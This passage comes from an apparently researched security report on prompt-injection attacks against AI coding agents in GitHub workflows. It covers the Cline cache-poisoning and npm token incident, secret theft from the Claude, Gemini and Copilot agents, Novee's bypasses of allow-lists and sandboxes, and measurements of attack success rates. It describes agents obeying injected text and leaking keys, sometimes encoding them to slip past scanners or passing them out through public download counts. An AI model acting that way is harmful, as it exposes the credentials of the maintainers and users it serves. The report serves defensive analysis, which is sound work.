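The workflow's GitHub token could only read the repository and write to issues. The workflow's only other secret was an Anthropic API key, which a thief could have used to run models at Cline's expense. Someone reviewing these permissions would have expected, at worst, a stolen key and some vandalised issues.

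The permissions did not cover the build cache. Cline's software depends on many third-party packages, which are slow to download for every build. GitHub Actions can save them in a cache, under a name called a key, and restore them in later runs. Khan explains that any workflow on a project's default branch, its main line of code, could read and write the same cache, even if the workflow did not need it.

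Cline's nightly release workflow also used that cache. At around 2 a.m. UTC, it restored the saved packages, built a test version of Cline and published it with the company's publishing tokens. An attacker on the issue-sorting runner could save altered packages under the key the release workflow looked up. It would then restore them and run the attacker's code, which could read the tokens and send them to him. Willison (2026) notes that the issue-sorting workflow used the same key for its own packages.

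An attacker could not directly replace the cached packages, because nobody can overwrite a cache entry and the agent's token lacked permission to delete one. But GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. So an attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine packages, then save their own under the same key.

According to Khan, GitHub did this clearing only once every 24 hours until November 2025, which made the attack much harder. GitHub then began clearing the cache as soon as it passed the limit, so a single run could carry out the attack in minutes. In the same month, GitHub (2025) announced that projects could pay for more than 10 GB. The faster clearing made a narrowly limited agent considerably more dangerous, and Cline added its agent a month later.

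The nightly release workflow contained no language model, so attacking it did not require prompt injection. It was a confused deputy of the older kind, like Hardy's compiler, because it had authority to publish and ran whatever packages were in the cache.

Security researchers already knew about this weakness. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, Khan (2024) described building a tool to find vulnerable workflows and at first dismissing some of its results as false alarms. Those workflows ran strangers' code but seemed harmless because they had a read-only token and no secrets. He later realised that they could attack other workflows through the cache. GitHub also describes the technique in its code scanner's documentation, but a small team could easily miss the weakness because GitHub gave workflows cache access by default.

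### Why a nightly token could publish a production release

The nightly workflows held three publishing tokens, for the Visual Studio Code Marketplace, OpenVSX (another store for editor extensions), and npm. Cline took more care with its production releases, which maintainers had to approve and which ran in a workflow that did not use the cache.

However, the nightly tokens could also publish production versions. The two extension stores tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same publisher. On npm, a developer can limit a token to one package, but Cline released both the nightly and production versions of its command-line program in a single package. Even the narrowest npm token for nightly releases could therefore publish production ones.

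The approval step did not help because it was part of Cline's workflow, and the registries did not check for it. Someone with a copy of a token could upload a release from their own computer. Khan advised Cline to publish nightly versions as a separate package under a separate publisher, with credentials that cannot publish anything else.

### The token that Cline failed to revoke

On 9 February Cline began rotating its credentials, which means issuing new ones and revoking the old. This succeeded for both extension stores, but for npm an employee deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline checked the result on npm's token page for the organisation, but that page did not list the exposed token and showed no active tokens.

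The way npm assigns tokens probably explains this. According to npm's *About access tokens*, a token draws its permissions from a user's account, and the version published on 17 February came from a user account named clinebotorg. *Revoking access tokens* tells users to look in their own account's list for tokens they have created. An empty page for the organisation did not mean that its members had no tokens.

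When Khan passed on the anonymous message of 10 February, Cline had a second chance to notice that the old token still worked. The company replied that it had revoked all earlier tokens and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. The audit was correct at the time, but it could not show whether the old token had been revoked. Cline now requires staff to verify a rotation by checking the credential itself, for example by testing that the old one fails.

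A shorter token lifetime would have made up for the mistake. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that from mid-October new npm tokens with write access would expire after seven days by default and after 90 days at most. Cline has not said when it created the exposed token or how long it was valid, but a seven-day token that existed on 9 February would have expired by 16 February, the day before the attacker used the exposed token, while a 90-day token could have lasted into May. However, teams have to replace a seven-day token every week, which gives them a reason to choose the longest lifetime available.

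### Eight hours and 4,000 downloads

The attacker published version 2.3.0 at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. According to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the attacker changed only the file that describes the package, adding an installation script that put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. The Cline program was identical to the previous release. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared.

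The editor extensions were unaffected. Cline compared the npm packages from the original exposure period with its source code, file by file, and traced every extension release to an authorised workflow run. It found no other unauthorised version.

The damage is usually given as 4,000 downloads. The figure comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), written for StepSecurity, a company that sells monitoring for software releases. Likhith calls the figure approximate and does not explain how he counted. The Hacker News (2026) repeated it and credited StepSecurity. By March, the headline of a company blog post had changed it to 4,000 developer machines, and LWN passed this on in *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

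The figure is believable as a count of downloads, but it doesn't show how many developers' machines were involved, since one person may install a package several times and automated builds download it too. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads of Cline's package for the thirty days up to the attack, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The security firm Socket's estimate of 90,000 a week, reported in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, works out at about 4,300 every eight hours. So the attacker seems to have reached roughly the normal traffic for eight hours. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which confirms that the script worked on some machines but doesn't show how many.

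People disagree about how serious the attack was. Likhith warned that OpenClaw runs as a permanent background service with broad access to the machine, which gives an attacker a lasting foothold. Plate, of the security vendor Endor Labs, found that the script neither installed nor started that service, and thought the attack looked more like a prank. An LWN reader added that OpenClaw is useless until someone gives it a key for a language model. Plate's account fits the contents of the package better, and the advisory rates the severity low.

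Bargury objects to that rating, and he has a point about the access the attacker had gained. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that the same kind of script could have stolen credentials from every machine that installed the release. Developers' machines often hold credentials. The harm was small because the attacker chose a harmless package, and Cline's defences did not influence that choice.

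### What is known about the attacker's route

Khan tested the first step of the attack on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own API key. Claude ran his code in every attempt, though he does not say how many attempts he made. He worked out the later steps, poisoning Cline's cache and taking its tokens, without carrying them out. He relied on Cline's workflow files and his experience with Cacheract, a tool he had written to demonstrate cache attacks and had used in reports to other projects.

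The evidence about the real attacker is less direct. Bargury, who investigated with the help of an AI agent, searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title closely followed Khan's tests. The account that opened the issue, whose name imitated GitHub's automation, closed it within about five minutes and changed the title to something innocuous. Three days later, the nightly release jobs began to fail in a way that Khan recognised as a trace of Cacheract. The anonymous message about working tokens came a week after the last of these failures.

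This sequence fits Khan's route well, and no other explanation on record fits better. But nobody has published a log showing the npm token being taken from a release job, or shown that the person who opened the issue also published version 2.3.0. Khan could not tell whether the poisoned cache entries came through the issue-sorting agent, although he considered it the most obvious path. SafeDep states that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened. Cline's post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done with the flaw and what someone did with the token, but not the steps between.

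Bargury believes the attacker was a bug hunter. The same account had probed a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for such tests, and the payload was harmless. This explanation is plausible, but it is still a guess about the attacker's motives.

These dates bear on whether Khan was wrong to publish before Cline had fixed the flaw. If the attacker got in through the issue of 28 January, the attack began twelve days before Khan's article appeared, so the article did not cause it. Khan's testing may have, because he used a public mirror and Bargury thinks the attacker found the method there. Khan could have avoided this by using a private mirror. By 28 January, Cline had had a report of the flaw for almost four weeks, but no one had read it. Cline later called its response time unacceptable.

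### Cline's fixes

Cline removed the agent and says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell. Its post-mortem describes the old setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Khan had suggested keeping the agent but limiting it to reading files and using the few GitHub commands it needed. An injected title could still have made that agent mislabel an issue or post a misleading comment, but it could not easily have put a program on the runner. Either change would have prevented the attack Khan demonstrated.

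Cline also removed caching from every workflow that handles publishing credentials. This makes each build a few minutes longer, but it protects the release jobs even if an attacker takes over another workflow in the repository. It is standard advice, and npm includes a comment in its sample release workflow telling developers never to use caching there.

In June, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced a fix for all users. A workflow that outsiders can trigger can still read the default branch's cache but can no longer write to it. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, so the rule should cover a workflow like Cline's. An attacker could then neither push the genuine packages out of the cache nor save his own there. GitHub has also added a setting that lets developers restrict cache access for each job.

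The third fix replaces stored publishing tokens with what npm calls trusted publishing. It uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service verify an identity for another. The maintainers register with npm which workflow in which repository may publish their package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived, signed statement of its identity, and npm accepts the release if the statement matches the registered workflow. The project then stores no publishing token that it could lose or forget to revoke.

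GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced trusted publishing in July 2025, months before Cline added its agent. Plate found from the registry's record of a nightly version that Cline was using it by the day of the attack. But npm still accepts stored tokens even when a package uses trusted publishing, unless the maintainers disallow them, and Plate concluded that Cline had not. Because the attacker used a stolen token, the release lacked the usual proof of origin, and StepSecurity's monitor flagged it 14 minutes after publication. Cline now says it publishes to npm only through OIDC and has no long-lived npm tokens.

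An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, showed in May 2026 that the short-lived credentials used in trusted publishing can be stolen and used, although GitHub had said when it introduced the system that nobody could exfiltrate or reuse them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the attacker exploited a badly configured workflow, poisoned a build cache, extracted the OIDC token from the runner's memory and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. InfoQ (2026) reports that the malware collected developers' cloud credentials. The attack did not involve an AI agent, but from the cache poisoning onwards it resembled the one Khan had described.

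Trusted publishing would therefore have protected Cline against part of the attack. If stored tokens had been disallowed, the attacker would have had no working token on 17 February, two weeks after the suspicious failures and eight days after Cline had removed the agent. Trusted publishing would not have stopped him from publishing during a nightly run, while his code was inside the release job. Cline relies on having removed the caches to prevent that.

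Another option is to require a person's approval at the registry, where an attacker with a stolen token can't avoid it. npm now lets a workflow submit a version that stays unavailable until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends giving workflows permission only to submit versions for approval. This restriction would have blocked the Cline release, and the TanStack releases too unless a maintainer had approved them. But someone has to approve every nightly version, which removes much of the benefit of automating them.

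npm is also phasing out the kind of credential that the attacker used. From January 2027 a stored token will no longer be able to publish a new version directly. Some projects had kept such tokens because npm allowed only one trusted workflow per package until September 2026, which was awkward for anyone who, like Cline, published nightly and production versions of the same package from different workflows. The limit is now ten.

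These changes apply to npm. For the two extension stores, Cline's post-mortem reports new tokens but not the separate publisher for nightly versions that Khan had recommended. The company says it is reviewing all credentials its automation uses. If the nightly and main extensions still share a publisher, someone who stole a nightly token could release a new version of the main extension, which many developers' editors update automatically.

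## Coding agents in build pipelines (April to August 2026): secrets in the runner's environment

Cline's publishing tokens were in a different workflow from its issue-sorting agent, so an attacker had to go through the shared cache to reach them. Many projects run an agent on a CI runner that already has the secrets loaded, which makes that step unnecessary. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, which describes a way to steal such secrets from three widely used coding agents, made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. He named the attack after "command and control", the usual term for the servers from which attackers direct machines they have broken into. Guan's attack needs no such server, because the attacker writes the instructions on GitHub and collects the stolen keys there too.

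Guan found the weakness in Anthropic's tool and then tested the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. In August, Elad Meged of the security company Novee Security presented attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Several of these agents had limits on which commands they could run or which servers they could contact, and the researchers bypassed those limits.

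### How the keys come within reach

A workflow on GitHub Actions usually receives its secrets as environment variables. The maintainers save a key in the repository's settings, and GitHub supplies it to the jobs that reference it. A coding agent needs a key to call its language model, and normally a GitHub token to post its answer. The program that runs the agent loop reads both from its environment. A shell that the program starts also inherits them, unless a developer has excluded them.

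Leaving secrets out of the shell's environment doesn't fully solve the problem. On Linux, a program can often read the environment of other programs running under the same user account, so the shell may still be able to get the model key from the agent's main program, which needs the key to work.

Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws in proposed code, started Claude without restricting its tools, let it inherit every environment variable, and pasted the pull request's title directly into the prompt. Guan wrote a title that told Claude to list the environment variables of the programs running on the machine. Claude did so and posted the result, including the Anthropic key and the GitHub token, as a "security finding" in a comment on the pull request.

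Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles issues, had safety instructions in its prompt. The researchers got past them by adding a forged section, made to look like trusted content, to an issue, and Gemini published its own API key. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that merely stating that a text comes from the user changes how a model represents it.

| Agent | Who could write the text | What started the agent | Secrets in reach | How they left through GitHub |
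|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Anyone who could open a pull request | The new pull request | Anthropic API key, GitHub token | A comment on the pull request, or the workflow's log |
| Gemini CLI Action | Anyone who could open or comment on an issue | The new issue or comment | Gemini API key | A comment on the issue |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Anyone who could open an issue | A maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot | Four credentials, including two GitHub tokens and a Copilot token | A file in a pull request |

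Any other secret in the same environment, such as a key for deploying the project, was just as exposed.

The Claude attack was harder for a complete stranger than it looks from the table. An outsider normally proposes changes from a fork, and GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows that run on a fork's pull request. The attack therefore works only if the project has chosen a trigger that supplies them. Guan says such projects exist but doesn't count them. GitHub doesn't protect issues in this way, so a workflow that starts when someone opens an issue can use the project's secrets, whoever opened it.

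The Copilot attack needed a maintainer's help, but he could give it without suspecting anything. Guan put the instructions in an HTML comment beneath a harmless request to debug something. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, so the maintainer saw only the request, but Copilot also received the instructions.

### GitHub as the outbound channel

A firewall that blocks unfamiliar servers can't stop this theft, because the agent has to contact GitHub to fetch the code and post its answer. An attacker usually has to send stolen data to a server he controls, but on a public repository anyone can read what the agent posts, so he can copy the credentials from the page. Lyons (2026) notes in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that the attacker can then hide the attack by changing the title of his pull request back to something dull and closing it.

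Copilot was the hardest of the three targets because GitHub had built three protections around the model. A filter removed sensitive variables from the environment of Copilot's shell, but Copilot's main program and its MCP server kept theirs, and the shell could list those variables. A scanner checked each commit for GitHub tokens, which it recognised by their opening letters, so Guan had Copilot encode the list first. A firewall let Copilot contact only approved addresses, but those had to include GitHub's. Copilot committed the encoded list to a pull request like any other change, and Guan downloaded and decoded it.

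A better scanner would help only a little, because the attacker chooses the encoding and can switch to one that the scanner doesn't know. The attacker can also have the agent leave off the start of a key, then add it back after receiving the rest. Running the shell under a separate user account with no right to inspect other programs would have been more effective. Copilot could still have followed the hidden instructions and committed a file, but the file would not have contained these four credentials.

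### Three bounties and no advisory

Guan reported the flaw in Claude Code Security Review in October 2025. According to Lyons, Anthropic asked whether he could steal anything more sensitive than his harmless first test had revealed, and he showed that he could. In November the company paid him $100, raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and blocked the command he had used to list the variables. It also warned in the documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that people should use it only on pull requests they trust. It recommended a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve each outside contributor's workflow runs.

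Google paid $1,337, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the company fixed the problem by adding more protective instructions to Gemini's prompt, without changing the agent's tools.

GitHub at first closed the report, saying that the problem was a known issue that posed no significant risk and that its staff could not reproduce it. Guan replied with the part of Copilot's code that filters variables, which showed that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It called the exposure an architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

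When Guan published in April, none of the three companies had issued a public advisory or assigned a CVE number, the identifier used in the main public catalogue of software flaws. Guan objected that some users had locked their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the danger. The companies did not answer Lyons's questions.

GitHub's reply to Guan suggests a defence for not publishing an advisory. An advisory normally tells people which version to install, and a design limitation has no corrected version. This argument is weaker for Anthropic and Google, which did change their products. A warning in the documentation doesn't replace an advisory, because people read documentation when they set up a tool, whereas security software checks advisories continually and alerts people who set the tool up a year ago. Many users who stay on one version do so to prevent a hijacked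 update from reaching them automatically, and it seems wrong that this precaution should leave them uninformed. Even without a new version to recommend, the companies could have told users to remove the agent's shell and require approval for outsiders.

### Blocking a command and removing authority

Guan also objected to the fix. Anthropic had blocked one command, but Linux makes the same information available as files, which other commands can read. He compared Anthropic's approach to whack-a-mole. He claimed that the method still worked in principle, but SecurityWeek points out that he had not tried a complete attack on the corrected version.

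Microsoft (2026) reported in June that Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general-purpose agent for GitHub workflows, could expose secrets when it read untrusted issues and comments. Anthropic had confined the agent's shell and removed secrets from the shell's environment. However, the agent's file-reading tool ran inside the main program, outside that confinement, and could open the file that lists the program's environment variables. VPN Central's *Microsoft Warns Claude Code GitHub Action Could Leak CI/CD Secrets* dates the fix to 5 May, in Claude Code 2.1.128.

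The other report came from RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, who had alerted Anthropic in January. The action checked that a human user had started it in one mode but skipped this check in another, so an issue from a bot account could trigger it. The variables on the runner included what an attacker needed to obtain a token for changing the project's code, though not the token itself. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* explains that an attacker could request an OIDC token, as in npm's trusted publishing, and exchange it for a GitHub token with full write access to the repository.

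Anthropic's own repository for the action ran the same workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action itself, which thousands of other projects download. Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days of the report. According to Tenki, which sells a competing code reviewer, the secrets could leak on GitHub through the action's public summary of each run or through the agent's tool for editing the issue it was reading. Anthropic has since turned the summary off by default.

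Guan's alternative is to start with no permissions and grant only the tools, secrets and destinations that the job needs. A code reviewer can read files and post comments without a shell, and an agent that summarises issues doesn't need a token that can change the code. The drawback of this least-privilege approach is that a reviewer without a shell can't run a project's tests to check whether a suspected bug is real. A team can run the tests in a separate job that has no secrets and pass the results to the reviewer. The reviewer should still treat the results as untrusted, because the person who proposed the code controls what the tests print.

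### The Novee attacks

Meged tested each agent in its default configuration, on the setup in its vendor's own GitHub repository. This answers an objection to the GitLost research, in which Noma's researchers had supplied the overly broad credential themselves. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors could not blame careless users.

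Meged attributes all the flaws to one mistake, in which a product marks something as safe at one stage and a later component relies on that mark while doing something more powerful.

#### Claude Code

Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, the second and third after Anthropic had patched the one before. Anthropic put every shell command through 23 checks designed to catch a second command hidden inside a harmless one. Meged got past them with an option of git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. The checks treated the option's value as plain text, but git treated it as the location of a program to run. This let him run a program of his choice and bypass the other limits on shell commands.

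Anthropic then removed the shell, but Meged got the secrets out with commands for reading files, which the agent approved automatically because they don't change anything. Such commands can't damage the project, but they can expose a key stored in a file.

For the third attack, he needed a new outbound channel and found one in Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-54316, explains that Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages was approved to open any address on the site without asking the user, even if the team had restricted the agent's tools. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads. By choosing which of the attacker's files to request, the agent could encode a secret in the public download counts, where the attacker could read it.

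The agent uploaded nothing in this attack. A filter that searched its outgoing requests for keys would have found only requests for public files.

Version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw, which had affected versions since 0.2.54. When MITRE's record appeared on 23 June, it listed no known exploitation. In its advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), Anthropic thanked Novee and said that anyone with automatic updates already had the fix.

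#### Gemini CLI

Google had described the problems in Gemini CLI on 24 April, according to GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). Corgea's *Gemini CLI* reproduces the full advisory, which covers two faults. One was that when Gemini CLI ran unattended, as it does on a runner, it trusted whatever folder it was working in and loaded settings and environment variables from it. If the job was to review a stranger's pull request, that folder contained the stranger's files, which could include a settings file that made the runner execute the stranger's code.

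Gemini CLI read the file before starting its sandbox, so the attacker's code ran on the host machine. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-12537, places the fault in the part of the program that launches the sandbox. This attack did not require the model to follow any instructions, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it.

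The other fault did involve prompt injection. A team could let Gemini CLI run tools without asking for approval but limit it to a short list of shell commands. In this mode the program ignored the details of the list, so allowing one harmless command in effect allowed all of them, and a planted issue could make the agent run any of the others. Witts reports that Gemini CLI also removed secrets from the environment of the programs it launched, but that those programs could read them from the parent program, as Copilot's shell could.

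Google gave CVE-2026-12537 the maximum severity score of 10.0. It fixed both faults with the release of Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and updated its GitHub Action in version 0.1.22. Gemini CLI now applies the command list in every mode and loads a folder's settings only if the workflow declares the folder trusted. Google warned that existing workflows might not work properly until their maintainers adjusted them.

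The new declaration leaves maintainers to decide whether a folder is trusted. Google tells teams that process strangers' text to follow its guidance on hardening their workflows and then declare the folder trusted, as teams with trusted contributors do. A maintainer could make the declaration without doing the hardening, which would let a stranger's settings file load again.

#### Codex

OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same folder, with more authority the second time. An attacker whose text reached the first pass as untrusted content could use that pass to write instructions into AGENTS.md, the file where projects keep standing instructions for coding agents. The second pass loaded the file as trusted, so Codex would treat the attacker's instructions as the project's own.

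OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. This protects OpenAI's repository, but other teams have to make the same change in theirs. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports the researchers' warning that organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. Witts's statement that vendors have patched all the flaws is therefore a little too reassuring.

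### What the later advisories changed

Anthropic and Google published advisories for these flaws, as Guan had wanted them to do for the flaws he found. Google's CVE record came two months after its advisory.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* shows why a CVE number is useful. Red Hat's OpenShift Dev Spaces, which gives programmers ready-made working environments, includes Claude Code 2.1.138. That version contains the fix for Microsoft's finding but predates the one for the Hugging Face flaw. Because the Hugging Face flaw has a CVE number, Red Hat could look it up, check its own product and tell customers that the included copy of Claude Code is vulnerable. But Red Hat lists the fix as deferred and offers no workaround that meets its standards.

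### What allow-lists can restrict

Guan recommends allow-lists. Meged broke several of them, but this doesn't contradict Guan's advice. An allow-list blocks dangerous commands that nobody thought of, which a list of forbidden commands can't do. But every entry also permits everything an attacker can make that command do, which is often more than whoever wrote the list intended.

Git can start other programs when it is run with certain options. Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, written for the security vendor Aikido, had found earlier that an agent limited to a few commands, such as one for editing issues, could still publish secrets, because anyone can read a public issue. It would be safer to replace a general command with a tool that does one fixed thing, such as adding a label to the issue the agent is already reading. The agent would then have no options to misuse and could not choose a different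 issue.

Lists of approved destinations have a similar weakness. They work well for a server where only the owner can publish or see the records. GitHub and Hugging Face are open to everyone, so approving the whole site also approves the attacker's pages. Claude Code could have been limited to the parts of Hugging Face where outsiders can't publish, though this would have been somewhat inconvenient for people who use the site's models. An agent that answers issues can't be limited in this way, because it must post its answer where the attacker can read it.

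A team can limit how much the agent can write on an issue. If the agent can only choose one of eight labels for each issue, each choice carries at most three bits of information. A key made of 40 random letters and digits contains about 238 bits, so an attacker would need at least 80 successful injections to get all of it, and the maintainers might notice 80 strange issues. If the agent can write a free-text reply, one successful injection is enough. But a team that allows only labels loses the helpful first reply, which may be why it wanted the agent.

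Restrictions on credentials work even if nobody foresees what a command can do. If the token can't change the code, GitHub rejects any attempt to change it with that token, whichever program sends the request. If the deployment key is in another job on another machine, no command on the agent's runner can print it. The model key is an exception, since the agent can't run without one. A project can at least give the agent its own key with a low spending limit, so a thief gets little from it.

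An allow-list can leak secrets even without an attacker. When a developer approves a shell command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the command, including any password typed in it, to a settings file in the project's folder. In early November, the security firm Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories and found 104,185 copies of this file, of which 1,122 contained what appeared to be real secrets (summarised in Reed, 2026, *SecBlog Weekly 011*). Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories when it also counted older versions of the files, shared settings and saved agent conversations.

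They included 122 keys for service_role, the role that the agent used in the Supabase demonstration. Apiiro did not try any of the keys, but one organisation it notified confirmed that its key still worked. Developers could have avoided much of this exposure by keeping the passwords in environment variables, because the saved command would then have contained only the variable's name. On a runner, however, keeping a password in an environment variable lets the agent read it, as Guan's attacks showed.

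## Experiments: how often agents give up a secret

Most of the researchers who demonstrated these attacks did not measure how often the injections worked. Experimenters who do measure this report an attack success rate, the share of injection attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rates published in 2026 range from zero to 100 percent, sometimes for the same model. They depend heavily on how the attacker words the request, how many tries the attacker gets, and what the experimenters count as success.

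### The same theft in different words

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave an agent a fake session token, a rule against sending it anywhere except one trusted server, and the task of summarising a web page. The agent could take only one action, either finishing with a reply or posting data to an address, using a tool that only recorded what the agent tried to send. The attacker controlled only the page. In each trial the agent read a clean page and a poisoned one, and the attack counted as a success only if the agent kept the token secret with the clean page and leaked it with the poisoned one.

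The researchers began with ten classes of injection:

- a direct order
- instructions hidden in the page's code
- poisoned search results
- a fake policy notice
- an attack in two stages
- a claim that a newer policy had replaced the old one
- forged tool output
- encoded text
- pressure from a supposed auditor
- text that steered the agent's choice of tool

Each attack class was tested 20 times on each of three main models. GPT-4o never leaked the token. GPT-4o mini leaked it in 10 percent of trials, which included every trial in the tool-steering class and none in the other nine. Llama 3.1 8B leaked it in 19.5 percent of trials but never leaked it in six of the classes.

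Rahman and Kim then expanded the tool-steering class into eight versions, all meant to get the token to the attacker. One was plain. In the others, either the token looked like a routine part of the job, such as a checksum or a setting, or the attacker's server had a name much like the trusted server's.

| Model | Success rate, ten basic classes | Success rate, eight versions of tool-steering |
|---|---|---|
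| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 27.5% |

These averages also combine very different results. On GPT-4o, two versions worked every time, three never worked, and three worked some of the time. One of the two that always worked on GPT-4o never worked on GPT-4o mini.

Rewording a single version also changed the results considerably. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of one of the two strongest versions and ran each ten times on GPT-4o. The paraphrases' success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with an average of 52 percent. An attacker can try several wordings and keep the best. Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tried two of the five would have an 82 percent chance of finding one that works, and one who tried three would have a 96 percent chance.

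That calculation slightly overstates the attacker's chances, because all five paraphrases used a trick the researchers already knew worked. When they wrote thirteen new pages with new pretexts, GPT-4o leaked nothing in 130 trials. But when they kept a page that worked and changed only the pretext for including the token, some of the new versions succeeded up to 60 percent of the time. A good injection therefore seems hard to invent but easy to adapt, and attackers can share the ones that work.

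Wording also mattered a great deal when Ye and colleagues tested the link between role confusion and theft. They wrapped one fixed command to steal a file in 212 different introductions and sampled 1,000 attempts. They then grouped the attempts by how closely the model's internal representation of the command resembled user text. The attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group with the least resemblance and 70 percent of the time in the group with the most.

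The rule against disclosing the token did little to protect it. GPT-4o leaked the token in 32 percent of trials of the reworded attacks with the rule and 38 percent without it. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because two runs with identical settings had given 32 and 40 percent. A broader rule, which listed ways of leaking the token and forbade sending it "in any form", stopped every attack in 120 trials. When the researchers kept the list but removed those three words, the leak rate rose to 49 percent. An owner who writes such a rule can't know in advance which phrase will matter.

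All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to what a current product will do. The experiment is more useful as a warning about tests that use a fixed list. GPT-4o's perfect score on the first ten classes depended on their wording, and a newer model's perfect score on such a test could too.

### Why ChatGPT kept the secret

Rahman and Kim also tried some of the reworded attacks on ChatGPT, where the model runs with OpenAI's own instructions and browsing tool. They used their own account, placed a fake secret in the conversation and asked for summaries of pages they had put online. ChatGPT did not reveal the secret in any of the 48 valid trials. The same kinds of attack had succeeded up to 100 percent of the time when the researchers called GPT-4o directly through OpenAI's API.

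The researchers do not know what made the difference. ChatGPT may have used another model, cleaned the pages before the model read them, run a separate injection detector, or had stricter instructions. The ChatGPT test was also easier to pass. Through the API, the agent had a tool for posting data to any address, but in ChatGPT the researchers connected no outside service and checked only whether the secret appeared in the reply, which may be the easiest kind of leak to filter. The result can't show how ChatGPT would behave with access to a mailbox or a code repository.

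Forty-eight failures also don't rule out an occasional success. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, extends to 7.4 percent. For Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attempts, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.5 percent. But if repeated attempts at the same scenario nearly always end the same way, the effective sample is closer to 72, the number of scenarios, and the upper limit rises to about 5 percent.

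### Agents with a shell

An agent with shell access can search for a secret that isn't in its prompt. Ye and colleagues tested such agents by asking them to summarise 100 Wikipedia pages. Each agent had a folder containing a file of secrets, and its user had warned it not to follow malicious commands in the pages. An injection hidden in each page told the agent to find the file and upload it to a remote server.

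The ordinary version of this injection succeeded on 26 percent of pages against gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and on 0 to 2 percent against every other model. A variant that also imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded on 56 to 70 percent of pages, depending on the model.

The researchers had another model read each transcript and count any attempt to upload the file as a successful attack, even if the upload failed. This is a sensible way to measure whether an agent obeys, but it overstates losses on networks that block unknown servers. The rates are also out of date, because the agents ran on OpenAI models from 2025.

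In June 2026, Tenet Security tested agents that developers were using in their work. The attack went through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software so that programmers can fix the faults. A website that uses Sentry normally includes a public key, called a DSN, which lets visitors' browsers send in reports but doesn't let them read anything. The researchers used such keys to submit fake errors with false advice on fixing them. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent fetched the fake report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the researchers' code with the developer's permissions.

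The DSN's scope is about as narrow as a credential's can be. Publishing it was reasonable when only programmers read the reports, but became dangerous once an agent with a shell began reading them too. According to Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the code could reach cloud-computing keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials on the developer's machine. The company found 2,388 organisations with DSNs that an attacker could use in this way.

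Tenet's widely repeated success rate of 85 percent is hard to interpret. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as the rate "against injected errors" in a test on more than 100 organisations. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, gives it as the rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Neither gives the number of attempts or a separate rate for each agent. Tenet's own post reports that more than 100 agents acted on the errors. If those were 85 percent of the attempts, there were about 120 attempts or more. A test on 100 organisations would have produced only 85 successes. The rate also depends on whether Tenet counted errors that no agent opened as failures.

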